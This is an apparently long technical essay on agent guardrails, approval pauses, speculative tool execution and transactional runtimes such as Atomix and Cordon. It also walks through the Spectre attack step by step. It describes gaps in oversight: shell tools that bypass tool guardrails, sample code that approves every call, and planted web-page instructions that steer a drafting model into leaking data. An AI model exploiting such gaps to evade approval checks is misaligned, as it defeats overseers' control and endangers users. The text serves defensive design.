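Whether parallel execution is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do before the guardrail finishes. Suppose one message in a thousand is fraudulent, each fraud costs the shop 120 dollars, and the agent always issues the refund before the guardrail flags the message. Parallel execution then costs the shop an average of 12 cents per message and saves each customer 0.8 seconds. Most shops would probably accept the delay to avoid that loss. If the agent only answers questions, a late alarm mostly just wastes tokens, so the default makes sense.

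A developer can also get most of the speed without the risk by letting the agent read and reason while the guardrail runs, but making the refund wait for its result. In the example, the refund tool would wait from the 500-millisecond mark to the 800-millisecond mark, and the customer would have a reply after 2.3 seconds. In general, the added wait is max(0, *g* − *t*), which is zero if the guardrail finishes before the agent needs the result. The input guardrail's setting doesn't offer this, so the developer has to build it, for instance by starting the check when the message arrives and having the refund tool wait for it to finish.

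### Checks attached to a single tool

The SDK also has *tool guardrails*, which a developer attaches to one tool. The guardrail checks the arguments of each call and can allow the call, return a message to the model instead of running the tool, or stop the whole run. The tool can't start until this check finishes, so the refund can't go out first. A rule such as "no refund above 100 dollars" is a line of ordinary code that takes far less than a millisecond, and it adds no delay for customers who never ask for a refund.

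Tool guardrails are also more reliable when several agents share the work. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so if a receptionist agent passes the customer to a refund agent, the refund agent's input guardrails never run. Output guardrails run only on the final answer, after every tool call, so they can block a message about a refund but can't prevent the refund itself. OpenAI therefore advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

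However, many tools lack this protection. According to the Python edition of *Guardrails*, tool guardrails cover only functions that the developer has turned into tools. They don't apply to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer, or to tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search and the code interpreter. A careful guardrail on the refund function is of little use if the agent can also reach the payment service from the shell.

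For shell commands and other sensitive actions, the guide recommends approval requests. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the SDK then handles each call to it as follows:

1. The model chooses the tool, and the SDK records the pending call without executing it.
2. The run stops and returns the pending call along with its saved state.
3. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, perhaps after asking a person.
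4. The application resumes the run from the saved state, and an approved tool runs.

The pause comes after the model chooses a tool call, and none of the tool's code runs before the person sees the request. The application can store the state and resume much later, though by then the order may have changed. To keep the example short, the guide's sample code loops over all pending calls and approves each one, so a developer who copies it unchanged will have an approval step that never rejects a call.

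The guide is stricter for cybersecurity work. It tells developers to compare each sensitive call's target, arguments and timing with the written scope of the job before the call runs, and to treat a review that times out as a refusal. A parallel guardrail, by contrast, lets the agent act until the guardrail is triggered.

### A pause that charges twice

In LangGraph, a framework made by the company LangChain, a developer divides an agent's work into *nodes*. A node is an ordinary function that reads a shared record, called the state, and returns changes to it. When a node needs a decision from a person, it calls `interrupt()`. LangGraph saves the state, passes the question to the application and waits, indefinitely if necessary. When the answer arrives, LangGraph runs the node again from its first line.

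The following node takes a deposit of 200 dollars for a trip and then asks a manager about the hotel:

```
function book_trip(state):
    charge(state.card, 200)
    approved = interrupt("Book the hotel for 900 dollars?")
    if approved:
        reserve(state.hotel)
```

On the first run, the node charges the card and stops at `interrupt()`. Two hours later the manager approves, and LangGraph starts `book_trip` from the top. The node charges the card again, bringing the customer's total to 400 dollars. This time `interrupt()` returns the manager's answer, and the node reserves the hotel.

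A refusal has the same result. When the manager rejects the 900-dollar hotel, the application resumes the node with the answer "no", which runs the first line again and charges the customer another 200 dollars. The customer would have avoided this charge if the manager had never answered.

The parallel guardrail is unsound, in the terms Ligatti and colleagues use for monitors, because it lets a forbidden action through. LangGraph's pause is not transparent, in the same terms, because it makes an acceptable program charge the card twice instead of once.

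The charge and the pause can be far apart in the code. A node can call a subgraph, a smaller graph that may come from another team. If a node in the subgraph pauses, LangGraph restarts both that node and the node that called the subgraph. The developer who wrote the charge may not know that the subgraph contains a pause.

Loops make the repetition worse. Suppose a node sends the manager an email with the question, calls `interrupt()`, and does both again if the answer is invalid. Each time the node resumes, it replays all the earlier rounds. If the manager needs *n* attempts to give a valid answer, the node sends *n*(*n* + 3)/2 emails, so three attempts produce nine emails. LangChain advises developers to pause only once per node and to have the graph return to the node when the answer is invalid.

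### Why LangGraph starts the node again

To continue from the exact line where it paused, LangGraph would have to save everything the running function was using, including its local variables, the chain of functions that had called it, and any open files and network connections. Python has no built-in way to write a half-finished function to disk, and a connection to a bank wouldn't stay open through the wait. LangGraph could keep the function in memory for a few minutes, but an approval may take a week, and in that time the server may restart or the developers may install a new version of the agent.

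LangGraph therefore saves only data. `interrupt()` ends the node's run by raising an exception, the mechanism programs normally use for errors. Any machine with access to the saved data can later run the node again, and `interrupt()` then returns the stored answer. If the code before the pause only calculates something, repeating it has no visible effect.

LangGraph's `interrupt()` pauses a run by raising an exception. Many programmers wrap risky code in a handler that catches every exception and carries on. If `interrupt()` is inside such a handler, the handler catches the pause too, so the question never reaches a person and the code after the handler runs without an answer.

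The other hazard arises in nodes with several pauses, because LangGraph matches stored answers to questions only by their order. Suppose a node asks "Offer a discount?" only when more than ten items are in stock, then always asks "Cancel the old order?" The manager says yes to the discount, but the stock falls to nine before the node resumes. The replay skips the discount question and applies the stored "yes" to the cancellation, which the manager was never asked about. LangChain warns developers never to skip a pause conditionally.

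In late 2026, LangGraph still restarted the node after an approval pause. Its November 2026 documentation describes a newer feature, available from version 1.2.12, that lets a developer specify what a valid answer looks like, such as a number or a yes-or-no choice. LangGraph validates the answer when `interrupt()` returns it, after the node has restarted, so a typing error by the approver probably makes everything before the pause run an extra time.

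### Keeping the charge to one

The simplest remedy is to put the charge after the pause, so that it runs only after the manager approves. This leaves a long check-to-use gap, since the price the manager approved may be days old when the charge runs. LangChain tells developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause: "Do not assume the pre-pause world is still valid." If the hotel now costs 1,100 dollars, the agent has to ask again.

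Sometimes the effect has to come before the pause, for example when the agent creates a draft for the manager to review. The developer can split the node in two. The first node creates the draft and finishes, LangGraph saves the result, and the second node pauses. Resuming restarts only the second node. But if the server crashes after the first node creates the draft and before LangGraph saves the result, LangGraph may run that node again. Moving the charge after the pause has the same weakness, because the node can still fail between charging the card and finishing.

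An *idempotency key* makes the repetition harmless instead of preventing it. The agent attaches a unique label to the charge, and the payment service stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result and takes no money. In the example, the first line would become:

```
charge(state.card, 200, key = state.trip_id + ":deposit")
```

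The key must be the same on every run, so it has to come from the saved state. If the node generated a random key just before charging, each run would have a new one, and the service would treat the charges as separate purchases. Separate charges need different keys, or the service will ignore a second deposit that the customer meant to pay. Some services don't support such keys, and others may delete them after a while. If the manager answers after the service has deleted the key, the node charges the card a second time.

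Developers have complained about having to arrange their code around the replay. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Anthony reports that one team found duplicate log lines every time a node resumed. The team also had steps that were meant to run exactly once so that a person could verify the work. Anthony wrote that splitting the nodes "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime." The team found an internal flag that shows when a node is resuming, but LangGraph also sets it when retrying a node after an error.

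Another forum member replied that LangGraph had no supported way to detect a resume and that developers should treat the replay as expected behavior. The complaint is reasonable, since the split exists only because of how LangGraph resumes. But a supported flag would help more with duplicate log lines than with duplicate charges, because a crash can also make a node run twice, and code that spends money has to tolerate repetition anyway.

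The reply also suggested saving a marker in the state to show that the work was done, so that the node could skip that work on the next run. But a node normally saves its changes by returning them, and a node that has stopped at `interrupt()` hasn't returned, so the marker would be lost. The developer could keep the marker in a separate database, but the program could still crash between writing the marker and making the charge. The customer would then never pay if the marker came first, and might pay twice if the charge came first. With an idempotency key, the payment service can record the key and the charge together. Anthony decided to start with separate nodes.

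People can also blame replay for repetition that has another cause. In *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, a user called neel described an agent for students that produced two messages after every pause. The first reply pointed to side effects before `interrupt()`, but neel had already moved the work that couldn't be repeated into another node. The messages were duplicated because the graph had two routes from the pause back to the model, and LangGraph followed both. The duplicates stopped when neel removed one route.

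Some companies manage approvals in a separate system, such as a ticketing tool. LangChain recommends that the agent then treat the answer to `interrupt()` only as a sign that the operator has come back, and look up the decision in the other system. One node submits the job and saves its number, and another node pauses. After each resume, the agent looks up that number and pauses again if the approval is still pending. Because the two steps are in separate nodes, LangGraph can run the pausing node any number of times without submitting the job again. If someone changes the request, the agent submits a new job that needs its own approval, so each decision applies to only one job.

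## Speculative execution, from processors to agents

A processor, like an agent with a parallel guardrail, often starts work before a check has finished. If it guessed wrong, it discards the work. Engineers call this *speculative execution*. Some agent software now does the same with tool calls, which are much harder to undo than arithmetic.

### Why a processor runs ahead

A processor can add two numbers in about one clock cycle, but it may have to wait several hundred cycles for a value from main memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a processor avoids sitting idle when the program's next step depends on that value. The processor predicts which way the program will go, usually from what happened at the same point before. It saves a checkpoint of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted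 path. When the value arrives, the processor keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise, it reloads the checkpoint and takes the other path.

A correct prediction saves hundreds of cycles, and a wrong one takes about as long as waiting would have. In both cases, the program's registers and memory end up as they would have if the processor had never run ahead. Designers therefore assumed that wrong predictions could affect only speed.

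### What the rollback left behind

Suppose a program holds a list of numbers and lets others ask for one by its position, *x*. Before it reads the list, it checks that *x* is not past the end. It then uses the number it found to look something up in a second table:

```
if x < length:
    y = table[list[x] * 256]
```

The check protects whatever lies beyond the list in memory, such as a password. In a Spectre attack, the processor runs past the check:

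1. The attacker makes several valid requests, so the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte is stored. The value of `length` has to come from slow main memory this time.
3. While it waits, the processor predicts that the check will pass. It reads the secret, say 77, and fetches the matching part of the second table. This places a copy of that part in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
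4. `length` arrives and the check fails. The processor restores its registers and discards the result.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places in the table that the secret could have pointed to. Place 77 responds faster than the others because it is already in the cache.

The check gave the right answer, and the program never received the secret. But the attacker can repeat the procedure for the next byte, and Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second this way on a Surface Pro 3. They also wrote a JavaScript version that read private memory from Chrome's process. Chrome had made its clock imprecise to prevent timing attacks, so they used a second thread that counted continuously as a clock.

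The processor's designers had defined the program's state as its registers and memory, and the rollback restored both. They left out the cache because it affects a program's speed but not its results. A rollback restores only the state its designers chose to track, so any other changes made by the discarded work remain. For example, PostgreSQL's counters harmlessly keep their new values when a transaction rolls back. Spectre was dangerous because an outsider could measure the changes left in the cache.

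### Cleaning up the cache

The obvious fix is to stop the processor from running ahead. A compiler could make it wait by inserting an instruction after every branch, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to degrade performance severely.

*CleanupSpec* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2019) instead extends the rollback to the cache. It records what each speculative read brings into the cache and what it pushes out of the fastest level. After a wrong prediction, the processor removes the new data and restores the old data. In the larger, slower levels it only removes the new data, since those levels place data at randomized positions and an attacker learns nothing useful from a missing item. In simulations of 19 standard workloads, the design slowed the processor by 5.1 percent on average and needed less than a kilobyte of extra storage per core.

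An earlier design, InvisiSpec, kept speculative reads out of the cache and repeated each read once the prediction proved correct. Most predictions are correct, so it usually had to read twice. Saileshwar and Qureshi first estimated its slowdown at 67 percent, though its designers had by then told them of a faster version. Undoing speculative reads slows the processor less because it adds work only when a prediction is wrong.

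However, cleaning up takes longer when there is more to clean. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) describes a later attack, unXpec, that measures this difference in time. In one example, the clean-up took 32 cycles longer for one value of a secret bit than for the other. Hiding the reads has a similar weakness. According to *Speculative Interference Attacks* (2020), instructions that the processor will discard can delay older ones that it will keep. The delay can change the order in which the older instructions read memory, and the changed order leaves a lasting trace in the cache.

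Other defences clean the predictor so that an attacker's training has no effect when the processor switches to more privileged code. Trujillo and Yan found in *TONTOU* that on recent AMD and Intel processors an attacker can retrain the predictor after the cleaning and before its next use, which is a check-to-use gap in hardware. AMD released a patch. Blocking the interrupts the attack relies on would probably slow the processor too much, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past computer processor defenses*. Intel (2026) left its guidance unchanged and said it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors.

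### Guessing an agent's next tool call

An agent also spends much of its time waiting. It can't choose its next tool call until it has the result of the last one, and a test suite or a slow website may take minutes. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a fast model to guess the pending result. The software works out which call would follow from that guess and starts it at once. If the real result leads to the same call, that call has already started. Otherwise the software ignores the early call's result and proceeds as usual.

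Across games, online shopping and web search, the guesses led to the right next call up to 55 percent of the time and cut the total time by up to 20 percent. Suppose a guess is right with probability *p*, and guesses and real calls arrive at average rates α and β. Over a long task, the share of time saved approaches

*p*/(1 + *p*) × α/(α + β).

Even a perfect, instant guesser cuts the total time by only half, because this simple version makes no new guess while it waits for a call it guessed correctly. With *p* = 0.55, the most it can save is about 35 percent.

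The method assumes that discarded calls have no externally visible side effects, or that the software can roll them back. Ye and colleagues consider this true in practice for web searches, email lookups and queries to language models when traffic is modest. They exclude deleting records and placing orders unless a repair such as a refund is available, though a refund compensates for an order without rolling it back.

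### Running tools in private copies

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. It is named after Tomasulo's algorithm, a 1967 method that lets a processor execute instructions out of order. In reference runs on SWE-Marathon, a collection of very long programming tasks, agents spent an average of 9,315 seconds (more than two and a half hours) per task running tools.

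TomasuLLM sits between the agent's main model and its tools:

1. While a tool is running, a small model drafts the next tool call. Another model predicts what that call will return, so drafting can continue several steps ahead.
2. TomasuLLM runs each drafted call in its own *copy-on-write* overlay. The overlay shares the project's files until the call changes one, and then stores the changed version privately.
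3. A tracing program records which files the call read and wrote, and also which files it looked for and did not find.
4. The main model eventually chooses its own next call. If a draft matches it, TomasuLLM checks whether the early result is still valid.
5. If it is, the main model receives the result, and the private changes become part of the project. If not, TomasuLLM deletes the overlay and runs the call normally.

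Results become visible only in the order of the main model's calls, even if the tools finished in a different order. An early result has to pass four checks:

*V*_reuse = *V*_act ∧ *V*_dep ∧ *V*_record ∧ *V*_effect

The drafted action must be the one the main model chose (*V*_act), and everything it read must still be current (*V*_dep). Its output must have the content and form that TomasuLLM expects from that tool (*V*_record), and its changes must still apply cleanly (*V*_effect).

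In one recorded run, TomasuLLM drafted a syntax check of the file `src/logic.js` and ran it early. The main model then edited the file, so *V*_dep failed and TomasuLLM reran the syntax check. The record of missing files also helps detect stale results. If a program looks for a settings file, finds none and uses its defaults, the result becomes stale as soon as the agent creates that file.

Predicted outputs never reach the main model. If a predicted output is wrong, the call itself may still be valid, because it ran and returned a real output. In that case, TomasuLLM keeps the call and discards only the later drafts that relied on the prediction.

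A test of a running web server has to wait if it must run on the server as it will be after the next restart, because that state doesn't exist yet and can't be copied. TomasuLLM prepares the overlay early but starts the test only after the restart. It never runs restarts, edits that the main model has not yet written, final submissions, network sends or calls to remote services early. It avoids the mistake behind Spectre by not running a call early if the call has an effect it can't trace. Similarly, *AOSpec* (2026) excludes effects that it can't isolate. It speculates on tools with side effects inside sandboxes that can revert changes to files and processes.

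### Speed, errors and cost

TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast as the same agent without speculation on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On 18 SWE-Marathon tasks it was 1.27 times as fast, though some runs reached a six-hour limit and were compared at equal progress. Speedups on individual SWE-Marathon tasks ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 times, mainly because some tasks spent a much larger share of their time running tools. The agent solved 41.7 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks both with and without speculation.

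Yu and colleagues sampled one call in ten from the SWE-Marathon runs to look for errors. In 4,010 records, TomasuLLM never accepted a result that it should have rejected. They calculate that the true rate of such false accepts is below 0.075 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound is somewhat optimistic because it treats the records as independent, but they come from only 18 tasks, and a tracing fault that affects one call in a project could affect many. Even at a rate just under 0.075 percent, an agent that makes 7,000 calls could have about five false accepts.

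Yu and colleagues also planted 20 hidden dependencies to test whether the checks would catch errors, since the audit had found none. These included a renamed folder, a random number in the output and a file read outside the traced programs. TomasuLLM rejected or held back every affected call.

The speedup requires much extra computation. The drafting models used 0.9 times as much graphics-processor time as the main model, and the tools used 56 percent more processor time. TomasuLLM used about 2.1 seconds of speculative computing for each second it saved. A company with many users might do better to use the same hardware to serve another customer.

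### Guesses that move money

TomasuLLM runs irreversible calls in order, so it has to recognize them. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of deciding which guessed calls may run early. Its system stores each user's past tool calls and offers the most similar one as a draft. The main model then verifies the draft, which is faster than writing the call from scratch. If the software executes the draft before the main model has verified it, it could pay the supplier a user paid yesterday when the user wants to pay a different one today.

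Song and colleagues simulated streams of 400 calls to 21 tools. Fourteen of the tools had irreversible effects, such as transferring money or deleting data, and 45 percent of the calls were meant for these. The draft was always the user's previous call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user wanted a different target. They gave each irreversible tool a severity from 1 to 10 and added up the severities of the wrong executions. The figures are averages over five streams.

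| Rule for early execution | Wrong irreversible executions | Total severity | Harmless early executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every draft | 124 | 800 | 255 |
| Run drafts for irreversible tools only above a similarity of 0.7 | 40 | 255 | 244 |
| Run only drafts for tools declared safe | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The similarity threshold prevented two-thirds of the mistakes, but some of the remaining 40 were of the highest severity. Raising the threshold doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. When Song and colleagues replayed requests from a standard set of tool-calling tasks, wrong drafts had similarities of up to 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33 to 60 percent of them. Two payment requests that differ by a single digit in the account number can send money to different people.

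The 124 mistakes are about three-quarters of the drafts for irreversible tools. That rate follows from how the simulation produced its drafts, and a better guesser would make fewer mistakes. The zero in the last row follows from the rule, which never lets the software run an irreversible draft early. The useful result is that the rule made about 41 correct irreversible drafts per stream wait for verification, while the 214 safe ones still ran early.

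The zero also depends on the simulation's assumption that tools are declared correctly. Yao and colleagues estimated that 5.4 percent of destructive MCP tools are mislabelled. If the same share of the 124 wrong drafts went to mislabelled tools, about seven of them would run in every 400 calls.

Song and colleagues also explain why the declaration shouldn't simply record whether a tool is idempotent. Deleting a file is idempotent, but deleting the wrong file even once does damage. The declaration needs to capture whether an early execution can cause a visible effect that nobody can reverse, which for some tools varies from call to call.

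### What a discarded query leaves behind

Running calls early can do harm even if they are only "read" calls. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law. To save time, it also searches for available apartments and requests current rates for personal loans, in case the user asks about those next. The answer uses only the first search, but the search company now has a record that the user may be moving, and the loan service has a record that they may need money, though the user mentioned neither.

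They call such a discarded request a *ghost tool call*. Let *S* be all the calls that the software sends and *C* those whose results it uses. If *O*ᵢ(·) is what an outside observer *i* can record, the extra disclosure is

Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) \ *O*ᵢ(*C*),

that is, everything the observer records beyond what it would have recorded if the software had sent only *C*. Nothing that the software does after sending a call can make Δᵢ smaller, because the record is on somebody else's machine. Mohammadi and colleagues themselves compare this with Spectre.

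The test of this disclosure used 30 tasks written for the purpose, each with a hidden sensitive topic. A language model was given the requests that an outside service would receive and picked the topic from a list of 30. It was right 44 percent of the time when the agent ran without speculation and 97 percent of the time with it. The figure stayed at 97 percent when speculation was restricted to read-only tools, and also when sensitive text was deleted from the record afterwards.

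The researchers wrote fixed plans for those tasks by hand. When a language model did the planning, the effect was smaller, with the figure rising from 34 percent to 49 percent. In a larger set of 150 tasks, it rose only from 8.0 percent to 10.4 percent, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Speculation generally seems to reveal more about users, but how much more depends heavily on what they ask and what the agent guesses.

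To disclose less, the software can rewrite a revealing query in general terms before sending it, or send the query to a local substitute, such as an internal search index. A test with the search engine DuckDuckGo measured the delay and the disclosure over 30 tasks, each run three times.

| Method | Median time per task | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 8.39 s | 30% |
| Speculation with unchanged queries | 7.94 s | 39% |
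| Speculation with rewritten queries | 8.04 s | 10% |
| Speculation with local substitutes | 8.45 s | 0% |

In this test, speculation saved less than half a second, or 5.4 percent. When tasks involved at least three queries at once, it saved 12.3 percent. Rewriting queries kept most of the gain, while using local substitutes lost all of it. Both remedies disclosed less than an agent that didn't speculate, because they also applied to queries the agent went on to use. A developer could therefore get much of this privacy without speculation. Rewritten queries and local substitutes may also give poorer answers, though the quality scores in a separate test were too close to show whether they do.

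The remedies again depend on labels, which here mark the sensitive parts of a query. The prototype assigned them by simple rules. When Mohammadi and colleagues compared these labels with those of a stronger language model, the prototype's labels for the sensitivity of the query's contents scored only 0.10 out of 1.

Software can also hold back a speculative query unless it is fairly sure that the agent will need the answer. With a required confidence of 0.3, the agent made 5.4 outside calls per task and the observing model identified 12 percent of the topics. Raising the requirement to 0.9 reduced these to about one call per task and 6 percent of the topics, but left very little speculation.

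Discarded queries also use up quota. In a study of nine tasks with a language model as planner, the agent made an average of 11.67 outside calls per task with speculation and 1.41 without. If all these calls went to one service that allowed 1,000 requests a day, the agent could complete about 85 tasks a day with speculation and 709 without. After that, the service would refuse even the queries the agent needed. Mohammadi and colleagues did not measure such effects on rate limits, and Ye and colleagues set them aside by assuming modest traffic.

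These experiments measure accidental disclosure, since they assume that the model doing the planning is trustworthy. In a Spectre attack, the attacker deliberately trains the predictor. Someone who plants instructions on a web page could similarly try to manipulate the model that drafts an agent's calls, for instance into drafting a request to an address that contains private data. The main model might refuse to make that request, but the software would already have sent it. A check on web addresses, such as OpenAI's comparison with an index of public pages, therefore has to examine each draft before it runs, not only the main model's own calls.

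## Agent runtimes that hold effects back until checks pass

An agent's runtime, the software that carries out its tool calls, can hold back irreversible calls until checks pass and let the agent keep working in the meantime. This is called *staging*. Several 2026 systems do this, giving developers something like a database transaction around tools that don't support transactions. Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

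### Sagas and Try-Confirm-Cancel

Long database transactions hold locks that make other transactions wait, and they deadlock more often. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction touches, so doubling that number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

They proposed splitting the work into short transactions *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, each of which commits immediately and has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. The database then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

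*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ  or  *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

They called such a split transaction a *saga*. If a saga has to reserve five seats and fails after three, the database cancels those three. It subtracts one from the number of reservations for each seat instead of restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. Other transactions can see the three reservations before the saga finishes.

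The compensating program must still be available after the crash that makes it necessary, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested storing its code in the database beforehand. Developers of agent systems may be tempted to let the model work out the repair when something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier agent system, SagaLLM, for relying on prompts for some of its operations, because the model can get them wrong.

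Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a pattern in which a service reserves a resource until the caller confirms or cancels, and a cancelled resource returns to the inventory. The seat checker's 15-minute hold was a "try", but the agent never received the reference number it needed to confirm the hold. *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, by Pardon and Pautasso, describes a version of Try-Confirm-Cancel that needs no change to HTTP. It assumes that each service was designed for the pattern, though, and an ordinary email server has no way to reserve a message.

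### How Atomix decides when to commit

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with staging and add a rule for when it is safe to commit. For each tool, a developer writes an *adapter* of about 17 lines. The adapter names the resources a call reads or may change and assigns its effect to a class:

- *Reversible* effects, such as a hotel reservation, take place immediately. Atomix compensates for them if the transaction fails.
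- *Bufferable* effects, such as changes to a local file, wait in private storage. Atomix applies or discards them.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as an email, wait at the adapter, which doesn't call the tool until the commit.

A transaction then runs as follows:

1. Atomix gives the transaction an *epoch*, a number that fixes its place in the order.
2. The agent calls tools, and the adapters record what it reads, the version of each resource, and every effect. If the agent sends an email, it gets an artificial reply that the message is queued.
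3. Once all pending calls have returned, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) *seals* the transaction. If a call tries to add anything later, Atomix aborts the transaction.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still touch the same resources.
5. It aborts and retries the transaction if anything the agent read is now out of date. It also runs any test that the developer has supplied.
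6. If all is well, it releases the waiting effects. Otherwise, it discards them and compensates for the reversible ones in reverse order.

Step 4 is the progress condition. For each resource *r*, the orchestrator maintains a number called the *frontier*. It may raise the frontier to *e* only when every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has finished. Let *R*(*T*) be the resources that transaction *T* reads or may change, and *e*(*T*) its latest recorded epoch. *T* may commit when

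frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

Suppose one agent is changing the address on order 881 with epoch 5, while another wants to cancel the same order with epoch 7. The frontier can't pass epoch 5 until the first agent finishes, so the cancellation waits. It then fails the test in step 5, because the order has changed since the second agent read it, and Atomix retries it with the new address. A transaction on order 882 doesn't wait for either agent.

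### Faults, conflicts and emails that should not leave

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench, a simulated shop in which an agent handles customers' requests. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes after the tool had acted but before its reply arrived. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates or half-finished changes. When each call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 57 percent of 30 tasks with Atomix and on 0 to 7 percent with six of the seven alternatives. The seventh, which restores a saved state and replays the work from there, reached 53 percent, which is too close to Atomix's result to tell the two apart.

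Atomix's advantage depended on how the faults were spread. When they came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12 percent, the agent completed 20 of 30 tasks with Atomix and 18 with no protection. The researchers point out that bursts mean fewer separate incidents per task. They chose the 30 percent rate to stress the systems, so a company whose outages are rare or clustered should expect a smaller benefit.

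The isolation test had four agents work on the same order at once, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. Without coordination, they caused an average of 4.97 conflicts per run. Locking the order during each call only reduced the average to 4.91, because the lock was released while the agent planned its next step. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also resulted in no conflicts, but agents then waited an average of 112 milliseconds, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders.

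Atomix's average wait in this test was zero, but that figure counts only time spent blocked, not any planning an agent has to repeat after reading outdated data. A harder test combined conflicts, faults and irreversible confirmations, with a real model call between reading and writing. In that test, the wait per run was 635 milliseconds with Atomix and 1,651 milliseconds with the workflow lock.

To test irreversible effects, the researchers connected the agents to a real email and webhook receiver. They ran 500 transactions that had to fail, for reasons such as a timeout or an outdated read, and 500 that had to succeed. Every system delivered all the valid messages.

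| System | Invalid messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restore and replay | 200 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel with its own email handler | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Compensation did badly because nothing can unsend an email. Try-Confirm-Cancel matched Atomix but needed about 50 lines of handler code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix, so on this test Atomix mainly saves programming. The last row shows how much the results depend on the adapter's label. Errors in the adapter's list of resources matter too. When an adapter listed too few, the researchers counted 66 violations in 200 trials, whereas listing too many only adds some waiting.

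Atomix adds about 8 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes. But it doesn't check on its own whether a transaction makes sense. In one experiment, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a rule of the task, and none once it had a check for that rule.

### Cordon's check of the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes that judgement the runtime's main purpose. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each call looks reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal something derived from the secret.

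Cordon records which earlier results each step draws on, so it can trace the message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key word for word. Commands change only a *shadow* copy of the files, and messages wait in an *outbox*. When the work is ready to commit, Cordon examines all of it together. For a transaction *T*, the rule is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

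Here *C*ₜ combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of outside effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the whole task is acceptable, no outside effect has been released yet, and Cordon can still undo the local changes.

The shadow copy is more reliable than a separate dry run because Cordon commits the same changes it inspected. In one test, a helper command that looked routine added a line to a sensitive SSH configuration file. The change was visible in the shadow copy but not in the agent's request. Network traffic is harder to contain. Cordon blocks it by default, but a command with network permission connects through a proxy while it runs, so its requests can reach an approved server before the final check.

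The main test used 45 workflows, each containing one of five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

A monitor that blocks everything would also have stopped all 45, so the results on harmless tasks matter as much. The success rate on a subset of τ-bench was 87.5 percent without Cordon and 90.0 percent with it, and on a subset of Terminal-Bench it was 100 percent both times. This suggests that Cordon rarely interferes with harmless tasks. Stopping all 45 is weaker evidence that Cordon would stop unfamiliar attacks, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address.

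They also ran the workflows with three approval policies and measured the time per task, including the wait for approval.

| Policy | Mean time | Approval requests | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Approve everything | 31.35 s | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | 36 | 1.42 million |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 40 | 1.45 million |

Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks finished 24.6 to 27.9 percent faster with Cordon than without it, partly because Cordon cut some unsafe runs short. The wait must therefore have taken about 12 seconds per task when every request was approved. A manager in a meeting will take much longer to respond. One request per task is a light load, but every workflow in this test was risky, so neither the number of requests nor the time saved can be generalized to ordinary work.

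In 15 trials, Cordon undid all of a failed step's local changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Restoring the files with Git, the usual version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume.

### Four guarantees, restated for agents

Database engineers summarize what a transaction promises as atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, or ACID. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, restate each promise for agents:

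- *Atomicity*: effects become visible only if all required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise, the runtime rolls back what it can or compensates.
- *Consistency*: the agent may reason differently each time, but the result it commits must meet the task's conditions and fit the evidence.
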